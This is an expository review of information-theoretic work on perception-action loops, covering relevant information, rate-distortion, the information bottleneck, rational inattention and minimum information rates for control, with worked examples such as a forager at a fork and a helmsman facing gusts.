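# Informational limits on an agent's perception-action loop, and whether they make its internal structure mirror its goals and environment

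## The perception-action loop and how information in it is measured

The perception-action loop is the repeating cycle in which the world affects an agent's sensors, the agent acts on what it senses and remembers, and the action changes the world. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a simulated creature on a grid. Every stage has a finite capacity. For example, eyes have a limited number of receptors, memories fade and hands shake. Researchers use information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, to express these limits in bits and work out the fewest bits an agent needs to do its task well.

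An agent that can use only a few bits of information is likely to use them for the regularities in its environment that matter for its goals. *Structure and Information Parsimony* (Charvin, 2026) starts from the intuition that the tension between scarce information and purposeful behaviour leads agents to exploit the structure of their interaction with the environment. If that is right, the internal structure of a tightly limited agent should reflect something of its environment and goals, though how much and in what sense remains open.

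### The loop as a causal diagram

*Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) represents an agent with memory and goals using five main variables. The sensor S receives some of the world's state W, and the memory M retains part of what the sensor delivered earlier. The goal G, such as food or drink, makes the agent behave differently in the same surroundings. Sensor, memory and goal together determine the action A, possibly with some randomness, and A combines with the world's own dynamics to produce the next W. If each variable has a new copy at every time step, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, the loop unrolls into a causal Bayesian network, a graph without cycles from which one can compute the probability of any sequence of events.

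Each arrow is a place where a limit can sit.

| Arrow | What a tight limit there looks like |
|---|---|
| world → sensor | blurred sight, few receptors |
| sensor → memory | most of what comes in leaves no trace |
| memory → later memory | forgetting |
| goal → action | the agent cannot keep its full purpose in mind while it chooses |
| sensor and memory → action | coarse choices, with one response for many situations |
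| action → world | weak or imprecise movements |

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention (a prosthetic arm could be on either side), and van Dijk leaves it to the observer. Biehl and Polani, in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, show that once the boundary is set, there is no need to assume a sensor separately. They start from two interacting random processes, an environment and a memory. Two environment states belong to the same perception if, whatever the memory currently holds, they give the same probabilities for the next memory state. Two shades of red that never affect the memory differently are therefore the same perception. Biehl and Polani define actions the same way in the opposite direction, grouping memory states by their effect on the environment. Adding perceptions and actions to the model does not change the joint behaviour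 of environment and memory.

### Measuring the flow

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once X is known. The drop from one to the other is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

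The mutual information between X and Y is never negative, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, is symmetric in X and Y, and cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

If a driver always stops at red and goes at green, and the two colours are equally common, the mutual information between light and action is 1 bit. If the driver ignores the light, it is 0 bits. When the light is red nine times in ten, a driver who obeys it follows the same rule, but the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits because the colour is more predictable. Mutual information therefore depends on both the agent's rule and how often each situation occurs, so any claim that a behaviour "needs" a certain number of bits rests on an assumption about those frequencies.

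In this literature, a channel is any rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each output for each input. Charvin uses the word as a synonym for a random mapping, without implying that anyone is sending coded messages, and this is the safest reading when the channel is a nerve or a whole animal. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution can achieve. A wire that flips each binary digit with 11% probability, for example, has a capacity of about half a bit per digit.

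The later arguments rely most on the data-processing inequality, which states that if X influences Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy cannot recover detail that the first copy lost. If an agent has no memory, the world influences its actions only through its sensor, so its actions cannot carry more bits of information about the world than its sensor takes in. If the agent has memory, its actions can also depend on what it saw earlier, so this limit holds only for sensor and memory taken together.

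Two sources can give no information separately but be informative together, an effect information theorists call synergy. Suppose a hallway lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch gives no information about the other. Once the lamp is in view, though, either switch reveals the other completely, which is one bit of information. This quantity is the conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z, written I(X;Y|Z), where X and Y are the switch positions and Z is the state of the lamp. Similarly, an agent's goal may give no information about its next step until its current location is also known.

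### Decisions and their value

Saving bits is trivial for an agent that has nothing to achieve, so the theory needs a measure of performance as well. The standard one comes from Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability P(w′|w,a) that action a in state w leads to state w′, and a reward R for each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent's policy π(a|w) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

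V(w) = Σₐ π(a|w) Σ_w′ P(w′|w,a) [R + γV(w′)]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and van Dijk interprets it as the chance of surviving to the next time step. For example, if an agent walks straight out of a corridor of rooms, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for stepping through the exit, the room beside the exit has a value of 1, the room before it 0.95, and the one before that about 0.90.

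This agent sees the whole state. In a partially observed process, an agent sees only a sensation s, which the world produces with probability p(s|w), and its choices can depend on the state only through what it senses. If the corridor lights are off and the agent can feel only whether there is a wall in front of it, many rooms become indistinguishable, and counting steps becomes useful for telling them apart.

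A task often has more than one optimal policy. On an open grid with the goal to the north-east, going north first and going east first take equally long, as does any random mixture of the two. Reward alone gives no reason to prefer one, but the policies can differ in how many bits of information they use. The research programme builds on this difference.

### Two optimisation problems

Rate-distortion theory, also due to Shannon, gives the least information a channel must carry to keep its average distortion at or below a level D. The distortion ρ(x,y) measures how bad output y is when the input is x. The least information is the minimum of I(X;Y) over all channels p(y|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

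Van Dijk works through a small example in which the input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the output should copy it, and the error is the distance |x − y|. A perfect copy takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a channel carries no information, its output is independent of the input. Its average error is then 1 if the output is always 0, 8/9 if the output is random, and 2/3 if the output is always 1, which is the lowest possible without information. A convex trade-off curve connects these two extremes, and no channel lies below it. If only the task changes, so that the output for input 2 no longer matters, a channel can copy 0 and 1 and send 2 to either at random. This brings the error to zero with 2/3 of a bit, less than half of what the perfect copy takes.

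To find points on the curve, one minimises I(X;Y) + β × (average cost), where the trade-off parameter β sets how heavily performance counts against a bit. The solution has the form

p(y|x) = p(y) e^(−βρ(x,y)) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. In words: begin with the overall habit p(y) and tilt it towards cheap outputs, more strongly as β grows. The habit itself depends on the answer, so the usual method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts from a guess and alternates between the two until they settle. Because this problem is convex, they settle on the true optimum.

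Somebody still has to supply the table of costs. Tishby and colleagues did away with it in the information bottleneck, which replaces the cost by a second variable that the compressed version should help to predict. Given a source X and a relevant variable Y, the problem is to find a summary T of X that minimises

I(X;T) subject to I(T;Y) ≥ λ

where T may depend on X only. Draw a card from a shuffled pack, let X be the card and Y its colour. The card carries 5.7 bits, but a summary of 1 bit keeps everything there is to know about the colour. The solution again has an exponential form,

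p(t|x) = p(t) e^(−βD(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. Inputs that support the same forecast of Y therefore end up together. With an agent's past as X and its future as Y, the bottleneck extracts the most predictive features of the past.

Results from this method may not be optimal, because the bottleneck problem is not convex and the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. Van Dijk reruns it from several random starts to lower that risk. Charvin describes how, in the finite case, the summary's symbols merge at particular values of λ as λ falls, so the summary loses whole distinctions one after another rather than blurring evenly.

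### From a limit to the structure of an agent

Researchers in this programme first express a cognitive limit as a limit on one of the information flows in the loop, then find the smallest flow that still allows a given level of performance. Finally, they examine what the agent that achieves this minimum distinguishes, stores and ignores. In the simplest case, the flow runs from world state to action, and its minimum is called relevant information.

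The claims about mirroring come from inspecting the optimal agent, and this step needs the most care. Any structure found there is a property of a mathematical optimum. Whether a given animal is near that optimum is an empirical question, and van Dijk says explicitly that the methods do not map directly onto specific biological processes.

Van Dijk offers two hypotheses for why evolution might bring real agents close to the trade-off curve. According to the effectiveness hypothesis, a species is under pressure to turn any spare cognitive capacity into better performance. According to the parsimony hypothesis, it is under pressure to save energy by losing sensory and cognitive capacity it does not need. On a graph of performance against cognitive burden, the first pressure moves a species up and the second moves it left, both towards the curve. Van Dijk cites estimates that the eye of a resting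 fly takes 10% of its energy and the human brain about 20% of ours. Cavefish have lost their sight and some moths their hearing. Charvin adds the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, cements itself there for life, and discards its tail, its light and gravity sensors and most of its larval neurons. These cases are good evidence that evolution economises on tissue, but concluding that it also economises on bits takes a further inference.

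Soon after Shannon introduced information theory, the psychologist Fred Attneave and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the brain recodes sensory messages to remove their redundancy. Barlow withdrew this idea decades later, because the brain has far more neurons at its higher levels than at its lower ones, which suggests that redundancy increases, and because a fully compressed code would suit the brain's tasks badly. Van Dijk replies that redundancy differs from irrelevance. A brain can discard irrelevant information and still represent the rest many times over. In his view, this repetition increases the resources needed for each bit the brain keeps, which strengthens the pressure to discard what is irrelevant.

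The distinction is sound, but allowing redundancy makes mutual information a looser proxy for metabolic energy use than would suit the parsimony hypothesis. Ten neurons that all repeat the same bit carry one bit between them but use ten neurons' worth of energy. The reply works best if the brain copies everything it keeps to a roughly similar degree.

The cavefish show that sensory acuity increases where it is useful and decays otherwise. This answers an objection that Van Dijk also considers, that nature shows no trade-off because evolution may simply push the senses to their physical limits. Toad retinas, for example, respond to single photons, and a blindfolded viper can strike within five degrees of its target.

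Much of the later work comes from the University of Hertfordshire, where Daniel Polani supervised van Dijk's and Charvin's theses. Polani (2009), in *Information*, proposed that a large class of principles based on Shannon's concept of information might complement known universals of biology such as the genetic code. Philosophers have reached a related view by different reasoning. Vakarelov argues in *The cognitive agent* that the function of cognition is to compensate for an agent's informational limits.

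### Limits on information and limits on computing time

Another long tradition of thinking about limited agents is easy to confuse with this one. The economist Herbert Simon objected to models of perfectly rational actors because real ones have limited time and limited powers of deliberation. He studied agents that "satisfice", or search until they find an option that meets a preset standard. According to Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, this described real behaviour well but gave no general account of what a limited agent ought to do. They propose bounded optimality. For a given machine and set of environments, the bounded-optimal agent runs the program that scores best among all those the machine can run, with delays counted in the score.

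Time is central to their examples. Suppose an agent has three procedures for choosing an action, with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is fixed at 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure, and if it is fixed at 8 seconds, the best program runs the 7-second one. The choice does not depend on how many bits each procedure draws from the sensors.

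Chess shows how different computational and informational limits can be. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program which eventually finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Yet specifying a move takes at most 12 bits, because there are 64 × 64 combinations of start and end square (leaving aside the choice of piece when a pawn promotes). The mutual information between position and move cannot exceed that, however hard the move was to find. An informational limit therefore constrains how finely behaviour depends on circumstances, but does not count the computation needed to work out that dependence. This omission is serious when explaining human chess, but less so for reflexes, habits and well-practised skills, where evolution or training did the computation in advance.

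The two traditions overlap. Russell and Subramanian count as bounded optimality a result in game theory that restricts the number of internal states a player may have, which limits memory rather than speed. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014), which applies bounded optimality to psychology, includes memory limits and sensory or motor noise among the bounds, and an informational limit could be added to that list. The informational programme differs in that it does not specify the agent's machinery, so its minimum holds for any agent whose loop has the same form.

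### Four kinds of mirroring

An agent can "mirror" its world in at least four senses, and it can do so in one sense without the others. The amount of information inside it can match what its task demands, it can draw the right distinctions, its internal states can change in step with the world, or the geometry of its internal code can have the shape of what it represents.

In a simple example, a lighthouse beam turns through eight directions, one per tick. Four neighbouring directions face the sea and the other four face the land. The agent must keep a shutter open while the beam points out to sea and closed otherwise, which requires 1 bit of information about the beam's direction.

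Suppose the agent numbers the directions around the circle and registers only whether the current one is odd or even. This gives it 1 bit, exactly the amount the task demands, but the bit is useless because half the odd directions and half the even ones face the sea. An agent that registers "sea" or "land" also gets 1 bit, and it makes the distinction the task requires. In Biehl and Polani's terms, its perceptions divide the eight directions into two blocks. Those blocks depend on the goal as much as on the lighthouse, because changing the rule for the shutter changes which division is useful, even if the beam turns as before.

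If the agent's sensor is covered, the sea-or-land agent can no longer time its actions, because "sea" does not reveal how soon the beam will cross the shore. To carry on, an agent needs an eight-state counter that advances with the beam, so that its internal dynamics match the beam's. The counter holds 3 bits, while choosing the current action still takes only 1. Reducing the information that passes from sensor to action therefore gives an agent no reason to have a counter as long as it can see.

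The counter's eight states can be arbitrary code words, with a lookup table giving each one's successor. They can also be eight evenly spaced points on a circle, so that neighbouring directions have neighbouring codes and every tick is a turn of 45 degrees. Both counters keep perfect time, but only the circular one has the same geometry as the beam. Merging states economically does not determine which of the two codes to use, and the standard bottleneck has a related limitation. Charvin proves that the bottleneck can characterise a channel's invariances, which are changes of input that make no difference to the output. It cannot capture the channel's equivariances, where relabelling the inputs goes with a matching relabelling of the outputs, as when the beam and the code both turn by one step.

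## The least information that lets an agent act well

The simplest informational limit in the loop is between what an agent sees and what it does. If the agent sees the whole state of the world, S can stand for both the world state and the sensor reading. Relevant information is then the smallest mutual information I(S;A) between state and action that the agent needs to reach a given level of performance.

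Polani, Martinetz and Kim introduced the concept of relevant information in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance* (2001). In the 1960s, the decision theorist Ronald Howard had already shown how to value information by the extra reward it brings, measured in the task's own units. Relevant information instead measures an amount of information, always in bits, so it can be compared across very different tasks.

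In the 2001 version, the agent chooses uniformly at random among the optimal actions in its current state. If the same action is the only optimal one in every state, the relevant information is zero, because the agent can act without observing the state. If each state has a different single optimal action, the agent must identify the state exactly, and the relevant information is the full entropy of the state, H(S).

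Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, later pointed out two faults in the 2001 version. Suppose a quiz contestant chooses between two doors, one hiding a prize of 100,000 and the other nothing. Knowing which door to open takes 1 bit. If the worse door hides 99,999 instead, the 2001 version still gives 1 bit, although the wrong choice now loses the contestant only 1.

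The other fault concerns ties. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and action 1 is the only best action in the first, while actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the second. An agent that takes each action half the time in the second state needs 0.31 bits of information, because its behavior depends on the state. It could get the same reward with no information by taking action 1 in both states.

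### The trade-off and its solution

Polani and his co-authors fixed both faults by letting the policy vary. Among all policies that earn at least a required average value, they look for the one with the least information:

minimise I(S;A) subject to Σ p(s) π(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ required value

Here p(s) is the probability of each state, and Q(s,a) is the expected value of taking action a in state s. For a single decision, Q is just the reward. A multiplier β turns the constraint into part of the quantity to minimise:

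L = Σ p(s) π(a|s) [ln(π(a|s)/p(a)) − βQ(s,a)]

The distribution p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) is the policy averaged over states, which gives how often the agent takes each action overall. The average of the first term in the bracket is I(S;A), and the second term favors good actions. The logarithms are natural, so information is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The next step is to set the derivative of L with respect to each π(a|s) to zero, while keeping the probabilities in every state adding up to one. Changing π(a|s) also changes the habit p(a), but that contribution cancels the constant that comes from differentiating the logarithm. What remains is

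ln(π(a|s)/p(a)) = βQ(s,a) − ln Z(s)

or, solved for the policy,

π(a|s) = p(a) e^(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the rate-distortion solution with value in place of cost, so a large β makes the agent choose the best action almost always.

At the other extreme, when β is exactly zero, performance does not count, so any policy that ignores the state is a solution. Van Dijk distinguishes this from the case where β approaches zero, in which the solution is the best of those policies.

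### Four signs at a fork

Suppose a forager comes to a fork marked by one of four equally likely signs. Red and orange mean food on the left, and blue and green mean food on the right. The reward is 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one.

The sign has an entropy of 2 bits. A forager that always turns correctly goes left half the time and right half the time, and the sign fully determines its turn, so I(S;A) is 1 bit. Half the information in the sign is irrelevant to the task.

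If the forager can make mistakes, its habit is still half left and half right by symmetry, so the solution gives the correct turn a probability of e^β/(e^β + 1). Being right 90% of the time requires e^β = 9, or β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The forager then needs 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits of information, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Correct turns | Least information (bits) | β |
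|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 4.60 |
| 100% | 1 | unbounded |

Raising the reward from 50% to 60% requires 0.03 bits of information, while raising it from 99% to 100% requires 0.08. Removing the last few mistakes therefore takes the most information per mistake. The value of β gives the additional information needed per unit of reward at each point. At 90%, one more percentage point of reward requires about 0.01 × ln 9 nats, or 0.03 bits.

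If β is set so that the contestant finds the 100,000 prize 90% of the time, the same formula gives less than a billionth of a bit for the version of the quiz show with a difference of one unit.

### Finding the policy step by step

Because the habit is itself an average of the policy, finding the solution takes the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which here has four steps:

1. Start with any policy that gives every action some probability in every state.
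2. Average the policy over the states to get the habit p(a).
3. In each state, multiply the habit by e^(βQ(s,a)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the forager has β = ln 9 and starts by going left 80% of the time, whatever the sign. After one round, it goes left 97% of the time at red and orange and 31% of the time at blue and green. These average to 64%, which becomes its new habit of going left. Further rounds bring the habit to 55%, 52% and 51%, and the policy settles at 90% correct for every sign.

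Each of the alternating updates solves half of the problem exactly, so the quantity being minimised never rises. The thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses this fact to prove that the updates reach the global minimum for an agent's last decision. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) show in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that the remaining gap after M rounds is at most proportional to 1/M.

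The condition in step 1 matters because the updates multiply probabilities. If a forager starts by always going left, its probability of going right is zero, and no multiplication can raise it. "Always left" also satisfies the solution equation, although it gets only half the food.

### Which states the agent tells apart

The forager behaves identically at red and orange because, in the formula, the sign affects the policy only through the values of the two turns, which are the same for both. Treating them differently would waste information. Suppose the forager turned correctly every time at red, 80% of the time at orange, and 90% of the time at blue and green. It would still average 90%, but it would use 0.58 bits instead of 0.53.

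This is the simplest case of an informational limit shaping the distinctions an agent draws. The four signs fall into two classes, which the task determines, as it did for the lighthouse shutter.

States that share a best action belong in one class only if the stakes are also equal or the agent must always choose the best action. If red and blue led to twice as much food as orange and green, the forager with β = ln 9 would choose correctly about 99% of the time at red and blue and 90% at the others. It would separate red from orange because a mistake at red loses more food.

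The second is that I(S;A) describes behaviour, and a forager could register all four colours internally but ignore half of that information. The result constrains the agent's internal states only if the limit applies to them. Suppose the forager's sensor can carry at most 1 bit about the sign, and the forager still turns correctly every time. Telling left signs from right signs uses the whole bit, so the sensor can carry nothing about whether a left sign is red or orange. The limit and the level of performance together force the internal distinction to match the task.

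### How ties save information

A state in which several actions are equally good leaves the agent free to choose whichever of them costs the least information. Suppose that green now marks food on both sides, so that two signs require left, one requires right and one accepts either. The forager can still be right every time, but the information it needs depends on what it does at green:

| Behaviour at green | Information (bits) |
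|---|---|
| always right | 1 |
| always left | 0.81 |
| left or right with equal probability | 0.70 |
| left two times in three | 0.69 |

At green, the forager does best to go left two-thirds of the time and right one-third, the same mix as across the other three signs. It then acts at green as it does on average, so green contributes nothing to I(S;A).

Van Dijk found the same pattern in a simulated agent walking through a small grid to a goal in the north-west corner. From most cells, going north and going west are equally good. In all of these cells, the agent went west with probability 5/8 and north with probability 3/8. The cells in the goal's row or column, where only one direction is best, determined these proportions.

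An agent needed 0.35 bits per step to reach the corner optimally and 1.19 to reach a goal in the centre. In the corner task it needs only two of its four moves, and it can use the same mixture of those two over much of the grid. To stop in the centre, it has to know which side of the goal it is on. The difference was even clearer for blind agents. With a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by 0.95 per step, the best blind policy had an expected value of 0.67 for the corner and 0.13 for the centre.

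### When the values depend on the policy

At the fork, Q is a fixed table of rewards. In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so Q changes whenever the policy does. The best step for an agent that never makes mistakes may be a bad one for an agent that will probably miss the next turn.

Polani and colleagues handle this with a double iteration. They compute the value of every state under the current policy, derive Q from those values, update the policy with the exponential formula, and repeat until the values and the policy settle. Their example is a colony of cells that must reach 100 members to reproduce. At each step, it invests some of its cells in growth. The invested cells double with probability 0.4 and otherwise all die. The rest of the colony shrinks by a fixed proportion. The value of a state is the probability that a colony of that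 size eventually reproduces.

When the uninvested cells shrink by half at each step, the optimal policy uses 4.84 bits of information about the colony's size and succeeds with an average probability of 0.28. A policy whose success probability is only 0.01 lower needs just 1.73 bits. With almost no information, the colony still succeeds with a probability of 0.20. Optimal behaviour in this task depends on fine distinctions between colony sizes, but most of them contribute very little to success. A nearly optimal agent could therefore have a much coarser view of its world than an optimal one.

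These numbers were calculated as if every colony size were equally likely. They also leave out anything the colony gives up to acquire the information, a limitation stated in the paper.

The guarantees weaken once Q depends on the policy. Polani and his co-authors saw the double iteration settle on a single solution in every example they tried, but had no proof that it always does. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain part of the difficulty. Ordinary planning algorithms can improve the policy one state at a time, but here the habit is an average over all states, so changing the policy in one state changes how much information the agent needs to act in every other. The policy also affects which states the agent visits, which changes the average too.

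*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund, 2017) shows that the problem is convex for a single decision but generally not over many steps. Its algorithm for the multi-step problem reaches a stationary point, which may not be the global optimum. Tishby and Polani use a different measure, which counts the information in all of an agent's future decisions.

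### Choosing the reference distribution

The habit p(a) serves as a reference distribution, the behaviour from which the agent pays to depart. In relevant information it comes out of the optimisation, but other researchers fix it in advance. For any reference r(a), the average cost of departing from it is

average of D(π(·|s)‖r) = I(S;A) + D(p‖r)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second term is zero only when r is the agent's own average behaviour. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the same result: the best reference is the average of the policy, and the cost is then exactly the mutual information. With any other reference, the agent also pays for having a habit that differs from it.

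The simplest fixed reference gives every action the same probability. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) attributes this choice to Rubin, Shamir and Tishby and points out that it can overstate how much information about the state an agent uses. Suppose the goal always lies to the north or east, so that two of the four possible moves are never useful. An agent that ignores its location and goes north or east at random uses no information about the state, but measuring it against a uniform reference gives 1 bit per step.

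A uniform reference also makes behaviour depend on how one counts the actions. Suppose the forager has two equivalent ways of turning left, say with a long step or a short one. With a uniform reference over the three actions and β = ln 9, it turns the correct way 95% of the time when the food is on the left and 82% when it is on the right. An optimised reference keeps both at 90%, because the two left turns split the probability that the single left turn had.

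In *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras first take the reference to be a policy the agent already has and can follow with little computation. An agent with no computational resources follows this policy, however poor it is. They then optimise the reference for a fixed distribution of states, in which case such an agent looks for a single behaviour that works well on average.

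They also found a practical problem with the optimised form. An average habit can give some probability to a move that is impossible in the current state, such as a step into an obstacle, and an agent with a low β cannot correct this. They fix it by adjusting the reference in each state to heavily penalise unavailable moves.

Optimising the reference requires choosing how much weight to give each state in the average. Van Dijk weights all states equally, so a remote corner has as much influence as a cell beside the goal. Archer and colleagues weight each state by the probability of finding the agent there before it reaches the goal, so the reference reflects the decisions the agent faces.

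Ortega and Braun interpret the formula thermodynamically. The policy has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which describes a physical system in thermal equilibrium, with high value corresponding to low energy and β to inverse temperature. The reference is the agent's state before it deliberates. Deliberation changes this state into the policy, and the divergence measures the resources the change requires, much like the work needed to change a physical system. On this reading, the reference is where the agent starts, so there is no need to optimise it. For living agents this remains an analogy, because nerve cells use far more energy per bit than the thermodynamic minimum.

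A fixed reference suits an agent that faces a new problem with old habits, while an optimised one suits an agent whose habits have had time to adapt. Fixed references are also easier to work with, because efficient algorithms exist for a closely related problem with a preset reference, as Tanaka and colleagues note.

The choice also affects what counts as a match between agent and world. The best blind agent in van Dijk's corner task uses zero bits about its location, yet it drifts north-west, towards the goal. This habit reflects where the goal is, but relevant information measures only what the agent must take in while it acts, so it leaves out whatever evolution or learning has already built into the agent's habits.

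### Rational inattention in economics

Economists reached the same mathematics independently. In 2003, Christopher Sims proposed that people respond slowly and imprecisely to economic news because their attention is limited, and he modelled this as a limit on Shannon information. His theory, called rational inattention, offers an explanation for why firms and households do not adjust at once to freely available data.

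Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied it in 2015 to choices among a finite number of options. Their decision-maker does not know what each option is worth and can gather information about it, but each unit of mutual information subtracts λ from the payoff. They show that the decision-maker needs at most one signal for each action, because separate signals for the same action would require more information without improving the choice. The forager treats red and orange alike for the same reason. The resulting choice probabilities are the exponential policy with β = 1/λ.

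Without the habit p(a), this formula is the multinomial logit, which economists had long used to describe choices such as how to commute. The logit has a well-known flaw. If commuters divide equally between cars and red buses, and the city adds blue buses that are identical except for their color, the logit predicts that each option will get a third of the commuters, which raises the buses' combined share from a half to two thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, the two kinds of bus split the original half, just as the forager's two left turns share their probability.

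The two fields interpret the cost differently. Economists treat it as the cost of acquiring information. Polani and his colleagues set that cost aside and ask how much information must reach the action. The equations match because an optimal decision-maker acquires no information that it does not use.

### Does mutual information measure the work of deciding?

One objection to this approach is that mutual information is an average coding rate, while the effort of a decision lies in computing it. The forager illustrates the first part of this objection. Suppose it reads the sign 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It is right 90% of the time, and I(S;A) is 0.53 bits, but its sensor takes in an average of 0.8 bits about which way to turn. A noisy nerve that signals "left" or "right" and is wrong one time in ten would produce the same behaviour with only 0.53 bits. In general,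 approaching the minimum with a noiseless channel requires coding many decisions together, which an animal at a single fork cannot do.

I(S;A) is therefore a lower bound on the information the agent's machinery must carry. By the data-processing inequality, no mechanism can produce the behaviour with less, but a real one may well use more. The bound is enough to support claims about how much information an agent must take in, but not claims about the resources its decisions use.

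Van Dijk reports Sinanović and Johnson's argument that mutual information is a poor measure of how well a system processes its input, because it depends on how often each input occurs. Experimenters cannot present stimuli with the frequencies an animal meets in the wild. Van Dijk replies that in a simulation the researcher knows all the frequencies exactly. That answers the objection for simulated agents, but not for measurements of policy complexity in people and animals.

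Grau-Moya et al. (2016) connect the divergence to computation by noting that a limit on it can also describe a decision-maker that can draw only a certain number of samples. Suppose the forager thinks of a turn at random according to its habit, accepts it if it is correct, and accepts it one time in nine if it is wrong. If it rejects the turn, it tries again. This procedure produces exactly the 90% policy and takes 1.8 tries on average. For any procedure of this kind, the average number of tries is at least 2 to the power of the divergence in bits, so every extra bit doubles the minimum. Finding the one good action among a thousand that are equally likely under the habit takes about 10 bits, or about a thousand tries.

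This connects bits to effort and explains why a well-adjusted habit saves both effort and information. But it assumes that every try takes the same effort and that the agent can judge a candidate action once it has thought of it, whereas in chess judging the candidate takes most of the effort. The low-information policy can itself take a lot of computation to find, because the alternating algorithm needs the value of every action in every state before it can begin, and an agent that already had those values could take the best action.

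## Minimum information rates for keeping a system under control

An unstable system can be kept under control only if information about it arrives fast enough. The forager at the fork, by contrast, loses only a little food when it has slightly less information. Someone balancing a broom on a fingertip constantly needs new information about its tilt, and below a certain rate of information no amount of skill will keep the broom up. Control theorists have worked out this minimum rate exactly for some systems and have lower bounds for many others.

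### The law of requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated an early limit of this kind, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. A disturbance D threatens to change an outcome E that ought to stay constant, and a regulator answers with a response R. Ashby first assumed that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the environment absorbs nothing by itself. In that case,

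H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

Learning the response R cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome E, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). For a given response, each disturbance D leads to a different outcome, so H(E|R) = H(D|R). By definition, H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R), so H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

Suppose a helmsman meets one of eight equally likely gusts and has four rudder positions. The gusts have an entropy of 3 bits and the rudder can carry at most 2 bits about them, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the ship's heading. If the helmsman can gather only 1 bit about each gust, at least 2 bits remain, even with twenty rudder positions. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. If the environment absorbs K bits of the disturbance on its own, as a heavy keel might, the minimum uncertainty in the heading falls by K bits.

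A helmsman can see a gust before it hits, but a thermostat can react only to the temperature, the quantity it should hold constant. The better it does this, the less the temperature reveals about the disturbance, so a regulator that reacts only to the quantity it controls cannot be perfect.

### What one bit of sensing is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that sense with controllers that act blindly. They had first stated their bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). A system starts in a random state X, the controller takes a state C that may depend on X through a sensor, and together X and C determine the next state X′. The reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), satisfies

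ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

The last term is the information the controller has about the system when it acts. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any fixed action can achieve from any starting distribution. It has to cover every starting distribution because a sensor reading changes the distribution the controller faces.

The proof uses the same idea. After a reading c, the controller is like a blind one facing the distribution p(x|c), so it can lower the remaining uncertainty by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over readings gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind. Since H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), H(X′) is also at least H(X|C) − ΔH_blind, and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the bound H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

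Suppose X is a fair bit and the controller, whose goal is to make it 0, can either leave it or flip it. A fair bit is still fair after a flip, so ΔH_blind is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit whenever it reads 1, taking in 1 bit of information and removing 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, it supplies half a bit of information. The final state is then wrong 11% of the time, so its entropy is half a bit and the controller has removed the other half. The controller reaches the bound exactly with either sensor.

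A controller can also waste the information it senses. If the bit starts at 1 nine times in ten, its entropy is only 0.47 bits. The same noisy sensor now supplies 0.20 bits of information about it, but a controller that trusts every reading raises the entropy slightly, to 0.50 bits. Flipping the bit every time without using the sensor would have kept the entropy at 0.47 bits.

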